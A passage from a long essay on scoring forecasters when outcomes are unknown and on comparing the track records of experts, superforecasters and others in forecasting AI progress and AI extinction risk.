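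The distortion in that tournament was small, but it can be much larger when a forecaster strongly disagrees with the panel. Suppose Kira believes a catastrophe has a 30% chance and expects the other panel's median to be 3%. If she is right about the panel, reciprocal scoring penalizes her 0.27² = 0.073 for reporting 30% and nothing for reporting 3%. Under a Brier score, her expected penalty would be 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.283 for reporting 3%, so copying the panel would add the same 0.073 that reciprocal scoring adds for reporting what she believes.

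A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% has the same problem in reverse when scored against a panel of worried experts. In both cases, the penalty does not depend on who is right.

Caring about the truth only partly reduces the incentive to conform. In the model with α and π, Kira would report 16.5% if she cared equally about the truth and the prize, but 5.7% if she cared nine times as much about the prize. A bigger prize encourages more effort but also more conformity.

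Milder conformity improves a forecaster's score even when everyone else is honest and rational. Suppose everyone starts by giving an event a 20% chance, and each person privately receives one clue. The clue is "yes" 80% of the time if the event is coming and 20% of the time if it is not. Someone with a "yes" clue should now believe 50%. If the event is coming, most of a large panel will also have "yes" clues and the panel's median will be 50%. If not, the median will be 6%. The forecaster considers these cases equally likely, so their best prediction of the median is 28%, well below their own belief of 50%.

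The problem disappears if the members of the other panel share their clues. A large panel would then know almost for certain whether the event was coming, so its median would be close to 100% or 0%, and the best prediction would be 50% again. A panel that pools a lot of independent evidence is therefore a good substitute for the outcome when scoring forecasters.

Karger and colleagues similarly answer the worry about private information by recommending large teams that discuss their evidence freely. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of twelve, as in the Covid study, it is 28%.

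Independence matters a great deal here. If there is a 50% chance that nobody in the field takes this kind of evidence seriously, the other team will miss it at least half the time, however many people are on it. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

Karger and colleagues reply to the concern about bias that organisers should choose forecasters with excellent records, because assuming that the other panel is wrong would then be a poor strategy. *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that the forecasters must also know that the others have excellent records. If a panel contains many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak ones' answer, and everyone will converge on it. The reply works for questions similar to those on which the forecasters earned their records, but it is much less convincing for AI risk in 2100, where nobody has a record and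 a whole field may share an error.

Scoring forecasters against each other's forecasts can penalise someone who is right when the group is wrong. AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave a pooled forecast of around 2050 for the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, which was decades too late. If organisers had split them into two panels at random, the panels would probably have agreed closely, and a researcher who correctly expected a solution by 2026 would have scored higher by repeating the group's date. A group's forecast can also be too early. A panel of researchers who shared Hinton's 2016 view of radiology would have penalised anyone who correctly expected radiologists to stay ahead until after 2021.

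To deter laziness and cheating, Karger and colleagues also suggest requiring visible contributions to the team's discussion, having outsiders judge the quality of arguments, and hiding who is on which team so that friends can't coordinate their answers. These measures may well work, but they don't address an honest error that everyone shares.

A simple precaution, recommended by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, is to pair each long-range question with a question about what the other team will say. Kira can then give 30% as her own forecast and 3% as her prediction of the panel's, and earn a good reciprocal score without hiding her opinion. But this score measures only how well she predicts other people's forecasts, not whether the true risk is nearer 30% or 3%. Similarly, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological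 Risk* (2023), people in a tournament on existential risk who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of the risk, but this doesn't show that the lower estimates were more accurate.

In another version, forecasters predict the answers of several schools of thought instead of those of a single elite panel. For AI risk, they could predict the sceptics' median and the concerned group's median separately. This would identify people who understand both sides and avoid treating either side's answer as the truth.

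### Rewarding surprising answers

Output agreement, the simplest of the other methods for scoring forecasters without outcomes, pays people for giving the same answer. In Lehmann's example, two people label a picture of a lynx. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. The method therefore discourages people from sharing what only they know.

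Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can reward people who give a minority answer. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. On average they predict that 15% will say "yes", but 30% do. Each expert who said "yes" scores ln(30/15) = 0.69, and each who said "no" scores ln(70/85) = −0.19. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

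Honest answers raise a forecaster's expected score because people who hold an opinion should treat it as evidence that others hold it too, and so expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This holds only if the group is large and its members started with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. The method also gives a lone dissenter no credit if the dissenting view is as rare as everyone predicted. If 3% of experts say "yes" and everyone predicted 3%, a "yes" scores ln 1 = 0.

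The evidence for Bayesian truth serum is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Lehmann found that in most of them, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the scoring. That promise encourages honesty by itself, so these experiments don't show that the scoring does. In one experiment, people who were asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who had been told that honesty would earn them more said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real.

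In a study of long-term energy prices, scoring experts against each other's forecasts would have ranked their answers in a way that no sensible measure of accuracy could. Experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, would have earned high scores, while those who forecast a rise of 26–50% would have earned a negative score.

### Using the crowd as a substitute for the outcome

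Proxy scoring requires only one forecast and no second panel. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) replace the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate of the event's probability, usually based on the crowd's forecasts. They prove that forecasters do best by reporting the true probability if and only if the estimate is right on average. They concede that any estimate made from a crowd will be slightly biased in practice.

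Their estimate is not the plain average, m, but a more extreme version of it:

m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

This adjustment turns an average of 70% into 84%. It improves crowd forecasts because each member usually has only part of the evidence, so the average tends to be too close to 50%. The adjustment matters much more for rare catastrophes, where an average of 10% becomes 1.2%, and someone who said 1% would score better than someone who said 10%. That is fair only if the crowd's average is also too close to 50% for such risks, and no resolved questions can show whether it is.

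Himmelstein (2021) describes a second formula, which averages the Brier scores a person would get under each outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with a crowd forecast c, this equals the squared distance from the crowd plus c(1 − c). The extra term is the same for everyone, so the two formulas rank people identically if they answered the same questions.

Proxy scoring may be useful for rare events, where forecasters would otherwise wait a long time for informative results. Lehmann reports that in a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, proxy scoring made judgments about low-probability events significantly more accurate than no scoring did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did.

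### Markets that settle themselves

Kira could do better if she had a chance to persuade the people who will determine her score. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, provide that chance. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the average market has 20 forecasts. The organisers then pay people according to how much they moved the market towards the final forecast. With r as the final forecast, q as the person's own and q₀ as the one just before it, the payment is

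r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose the market is at 10% and Kira moves it to 20%. If later forecasters find her evidence convincing and the last one moves it to 25%, she earns 0.085. If they move it back to 10%, she loses 0.037. Someone who just repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so there is no reward for everyone giving the same lazy answer.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence arrives after them for the final forecast to test theirs fairly. Nobody knows in advance who will be last. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) observes that the last trader is extremely powerful and could otherwise manipulate the result.

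Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone is rational and starts from the same beliefs, and if their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is the hardest to accept for AI risk. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, but the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration shared their evidence for eight weeks and still disagreed. If the forecasters who follow Kira are mostly sceptics, she will probably lose money even if she is right.

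Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, and the experiments on similar ones are inconclusive. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people estimated the share of black balls in an urn. A market that settled at its own closing price was as accurate as an ordinary one, but many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have understood how the two differed. In another experiment, with 78 people, the self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

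*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version in which a random draw picks the winning side. If the final price is 30%, "yes" has a 30% chance of winning. The paper argues that participants would share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the truth would settle the market, but it acknowledges that part of this reasoning is not fully formal.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found too little evidence to recommend any of them yet for use in science, policy or business. One reason is that most are too complicated for participants to understand how their answers affect their pay.

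### Finding good forecasters early

Agreement with other forecasters may be more useful for identifying skilled forecasters than for settling a particular question. The usual way of finding superforecasters takes about nine months and more than 100 resolved questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews over 40 quicker measures of five types. Past accuracy was the best guide to skill. Agreement with other forecasters came second, ahead of expertise, psychological tests and behavior on forecasting sites.

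Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project. The scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as Brier scores based on actual outcomes did.

Some simple algebra explains why this works and when it fails. A forecaster's squared distance from the crowd is

(own error)² + (crowd's error)² − 2 × (own error) × (crowd's error)

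If the crowd's error is small, the first term dominates, so accurate people are closest to the crowd. If the crowd's error is large, the last term gives better scores to people who make the same mistake. Suppose the true probability is 30% and the crowd says 3%. Someone who says 25% has a squared error of 0.0025 but a squared distance from the crowd of 0.048. Someone who says 5% has a squared error of 0.0625, which is 25 times worse, but a squared distance of only 0.0004. Proxy scoring would give the second person a much better score.

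Results from real tournaments also vary. In a 2023 study that Lehmann describes, Atanasov and colleagues combined ordinary scores on resolved questions with proxy scores on open ones. The combined score predicted final accuracy better than scores on resolved questions alone, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. But the proxy scores predicted accuracy extremely well in one tournament and hardly at all in another, and the study did not explain why. Before using proxy scores on a new subject, it makes sense to check them against questions that resolve soon.

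Short tests can identify good forecasters even without a crowd. In 2024, Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which combines real forecasting questions with puzzles. In the puzzles, people continue patterns, reason about probabilities and revise an estimate when new evidence arrives. One puzzle tests whether they realise that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10. The full test explains over 60% of the variation in how well people forecast elsewhere, but the real questions take a month or more to resolve. The puzzles alone explain about 40% and give a result immediately. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes related tests in which each puzzle is chosen based on the person's earlier answers.

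The proficiency test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones. It could help organisers decide whom to leave off a panel, but it would help much less in choosing between two capable people who disagree about AI.

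## Who has forecast AI progress accurately

People's earlier forecasts about AI might help us decide which of two capable people to believe about it, a question that puzzles can't settle. Several groups have recorded dated forecasts since late 2024. Enough of these forecasts have resolved to show who foresaw the right developments, and who expected them too early or too late.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

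In December 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the answers, describes them as fairly junior and unusually worried about AI. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

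The table's last column gives a pace multiplier, like the one for *AI 2027*, so a multiplier above 1 means the median forecast was too slow. The revenue multiplier is based on a comparison of logarithms.

| | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
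| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The median forecast had the direction right every time, but it was too slow on revenue and two of the benchmarks, too fast on SWE-bench, and much too fast on public concern.

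The survey's combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right only because two errors cancelled. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model part-way through the survey, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) notes that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was for a score that o3 had already beaten. People who answered afterwards forecast a score about 10% too high.

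Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The three companies' true starting point was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth to that figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, which would have removed about 40% of the error.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave this 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three resolved "yes". The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Most of the penalty comes from the 30% forecast, which was low because many forecasters doubted that AI could give non-experts much help with such weapons.

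Epoch AI then compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily produce that gap between the groups (p = 0.39). Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, however, so the second group contained few real sceptics.

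People can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree about dates. Epoch AI gives the example of *AI 2027* author Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree crucially about how much a high benchmark score indicates progress towards AI that can do everything. Forecasting the scores correctly would not show which of them is right about that.

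Even the best individual records were mixed. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported forecasting too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger and more varied exercise in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, which the institute will send out monthly for three years.

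The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the first three rounds, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of comparisons, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. Experts' forecasts hardly differed by profession. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a significant gap, not many more than would be expected by chance.

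Few of the panel's questions have resolved, and the early results mostly show that all groups expected slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. However, a reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

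The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 became outdated almost as fast. Experts forecast that the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, by METR's measure, would be 3.4 hours. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

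Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives the panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which their forecast reaches about halfway between 2050 and 2065.

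LEAP has no earlier forecasts of AGI's arrival date to compare with these. The institute did ask twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a technology of the millennium. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The superforecasters began with lower expectations than the experts, and the gap between them roughly halved.

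In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders somewhat overestimated it. For instance, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

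LEAP's figures support that ranking more clearly for the public than for superforecasters, who mostly agreed with the experts and by 2026 gave slightly earlier dates. The superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

Todd is also on the panel, and grades Todd's own forecasts in the same article. Of five formal forecasts, three were within the range Todd had given and two were much too slow. One of these allows a rough comparison between the panel and the AI Digest respondents. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which matched the best score at that time. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. On this benchmark, at least, a self-selected group of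 AI enthusiasts and worriers was much more accurate than a panel chosen for its credentials.

Some caution about Todd's self-assessment is sensible. Todd's best-known article on the subject argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and admitting to having predicted progress that was too slow makes that argument look stronger. But most of the numbers are public, and Todd also reports a forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

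### Mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054, slightly later than in the autumn 2023 survey. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The median forecast implied a wait of about 29 years, roughly 17 times the actual wait of 21 months.

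By October AI had solved hundreds more open problems. Mathematicians were as surprised as AI researchers. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of one result, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction".

According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), analysts calculate a date like 2054 from the probabilities that researchers in this series of surveys give for particular years. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves. Both steps require judgment. The wording of the question matters even more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median date differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the 2023 survey asked about machines that can do every task or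 about the full automation of labour. But a miss of 28 years on a fairly concrete question is probably too large to attribute to curve-fitting.

People who followed AI more closely did only slightly better. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. At the start of 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable at the end of the year to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference would publish.

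Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. In this case, the benchmark was a better guide to what AI could do than the forecasters' doubts about it, although people often warn that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress, which he predicted in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

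### Company leaders

Todd suggests reading a six-month forecast from the head of an AI company as six to eighteen months. Progress would then run at between a third of the predicted speed and the full speed.

The rule doesn't specify how to treat longer forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. If the delay never exceeds a year, the latest date moves from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, here three years, the latest date is the start of 2034. Todd's evidence covers only 18 months, so it can't show which version is right.

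The same people have a much worse record under stricter grading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026 and counted one success, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures were claims about 2025 by company leaders: Amodei said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth was Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

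Both assessments can be right. The site gives no credit for a near miss, while Todd asks how late the events were. The site also picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme. All five settled forecasts said AI would do something by a certain date, so a forecaster who underestimated AI progress could not have appeared among the failures.

### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics who expected AI to change the economy slowly have so far been right. Most forecasters agreed with them, including Todd, who reports no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

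The evidence on jobs is less clear. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in America than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, with AI as a possible cause. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, and that period does not end until 2030.

People who expected little to change were also right on a question in the AI Digest survey. A few respondents thought that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market, but only 0.625% did.

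Sceptics deserve credit for these results, but people who expected rapid technical progress and slow economic change deserve almost as much. If a sceptic gave 95% to "no large effect on GDP by late 2026" and an enthusiast gave it 90%, the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by only 1.06 to 1. It would favour the sceptic much more over someone who had expected explosive economic growth by then.

Sceptical forecasts about AI capabilities have done badly. Marcus's remark about Schmidt is the clearest failure here, although one remark is not a full record of his forecasts, just as the remark about radiologists is not a full record of Hinton's. Sceptics commonly argue that AI becomes impressive quickly but useful slowly. Revenue counts against this view, since even the bullish AI Digest respondents expected only about half of what the companies earned. But revenue measures how much customers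 will pay rather than how much more they produce.

Some sceptics never made a forecast that could fail. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have called an AI solution to a Millennium problem a reason to panic. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted AI could do this, and then name a new test. Sceptics who change the test avoid being proved wrong, much as forecasters do when they keep postponing a deadline.

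### How little one result can settle

The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have both warned about the dangers of AI but disagree about how it will develop. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy over several years before it far exceeds human abilities, while Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change. In early 2022, after a long public debate, Christiano put the chance that an AI would be good enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

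AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about two-thirds of the weight. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92 / 0.84). Neither of them predicted the medal, since both thought it unlikely.

The result also depended on the exact question. Christiano would have won a bet on whether AI would solve the hardest problem in the competition. He gave that a 4% chance, and none of the models that won gold in 2025 solved it, as Planned Obsolescence notes.

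The link between the medal and the larger disagreement is also not very strong. Someone could share Christiano's view of the economy and still expect quick progress in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the medal a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). That ratio, 3.7 to 1, is larger than the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky but still modest.

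It would take five independent results at 2 to 1 to pass odds of 20 to 1. It takes far more when the forecasters' probabilities are closer together. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster gains an average of only 0.022 in log score over the second per question, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 140 independent questions. The AI Digest survey had eleven questions, one of which the organisers could not resolve.

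### Many answers, few outcomes

Those questions were not independent either. The reasoning methods behind o3 raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks tend to rise together across models.

A forecasting survey can have many participants but provide little independent evidence. AI Digest invited people to add ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and 77% of the 906 usable ranges did, which looks like excellent calibration. But those ranges cover only seven outcomes. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer. If two or three benchmarks had surprised people as much as revenue did, the group would have looked overconfident even with the same forecasts.

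The outcomes are less exact than their decimals suggest. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems, and the organisers took it from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because some possibly stronger models had not been tested. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raises the pace from 1.18 to 1.35.

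Who chooses the questions also affects which forecasters look accurate. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, because its designers wanted to track the kind of future that *AI 2027* describes. AI had passed the human baseline on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Labour economists would probably have asked more about wages, hiring and productivity, areas where people who expected slow change have done better.

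## Whether a good near-term record shows whom to trust on AI risk

Since late 2024, people who expected fast AI progress have mostly forecast it better than people who expected slow progress. Many of them are also more worried about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct test of whether their better record is a reason to trust their estimates of the danger too, because it asked the same people about the next few years and about human extinction.

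### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats, and others studied existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030 and gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

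The table gives median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, and extinction includes a fall to below 5,000 people. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
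| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates overlapped more than their medians suggest. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put it at 12% or more (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

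Months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is unlikely. As evidence, they cite their finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. A more innocent explanation is also possible, since someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

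The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51%) than superforecasters (19%). The format of the questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute staff member thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament did not test this.

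### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

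Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what happened.

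| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and energy, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

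The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against a strong link, but accuracy on 38 questions is a crude measure of skill. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If noise in the accuracy scores halved a real correlation of 0.25, the result would probably not have been significant.

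By contrast, participants with good reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of every risk. This may reflect better judgment, but Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were, which lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified. The scoring can also penalize overestimates more heavily than underestimates. If the panel's median is 3%, someone who expects it to be 30% gets a penalty of 0.073, while someone who expects 0.01% gets a penalty of only 0.0009.

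### How much the AI results favour the experts

If the four AI results were independent, we could multiply their ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, using unrounded figures. Someone who started out trusting the groups equally would then give the experts 98.5% of the weight.

The four results were not independent. Three are test scores for language models, and the same improvements in those models helped to win the Olympiad medal. Suppose only two things could have happened, a surge in language models that would produce all four results or a slower advance that would produce none. If experts gave the surge a 25% chance and superforecasters gave it 9%, the results would favor the experts by 2.8 to 1, however many tests confirmed the surge. The true ratio is probably closer to the 2 to 4 for a single question than to 65.

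The advantage disappears over all 38 questions. Small disadvantages on the other questions can cancel even a 65 to 1 lead. If the superforecasters had led by only 1.13 to 1 on each of the other 34 questions, and those were independent, the total would be even. The institute found parity by comparing average accuracy, not by multiplying ratios, so the overall ratio may not be exactly 1.

There is a good case for counting only the AI questions, because the experts who misjudged hydrogen were mostly not the ones who forecast AI, and a climate scientist's mistake is weak evidence about a computer scientist's judgment. But choosing the four questions after seeing the answers favours whoever did well on them. The group is also small. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that on some of the tournament's other AI questions, only five to seven domain experts gave a forecast.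 A ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of the AI experts on AI progress seems reasonable, but it should not extend to pandemics or nuclear war.

### Splitting the risk in two

The four results concern what AI can do. To see how far they bear on extinction, we can split the risk into the chance of advanced AI by some date and the chance of extinction if it arrives:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI) × P(extinction given advanced AI) + P(no advanced AI) × P(extinction given no advanced AI)

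A survey after the tournament asked about both parts. It defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in a year than in any earlier year. The table leaves out the second half of the formula.

| | Transformative AI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 1% | 0.038% |
| Experts | 16% | 3% | 0.48% |

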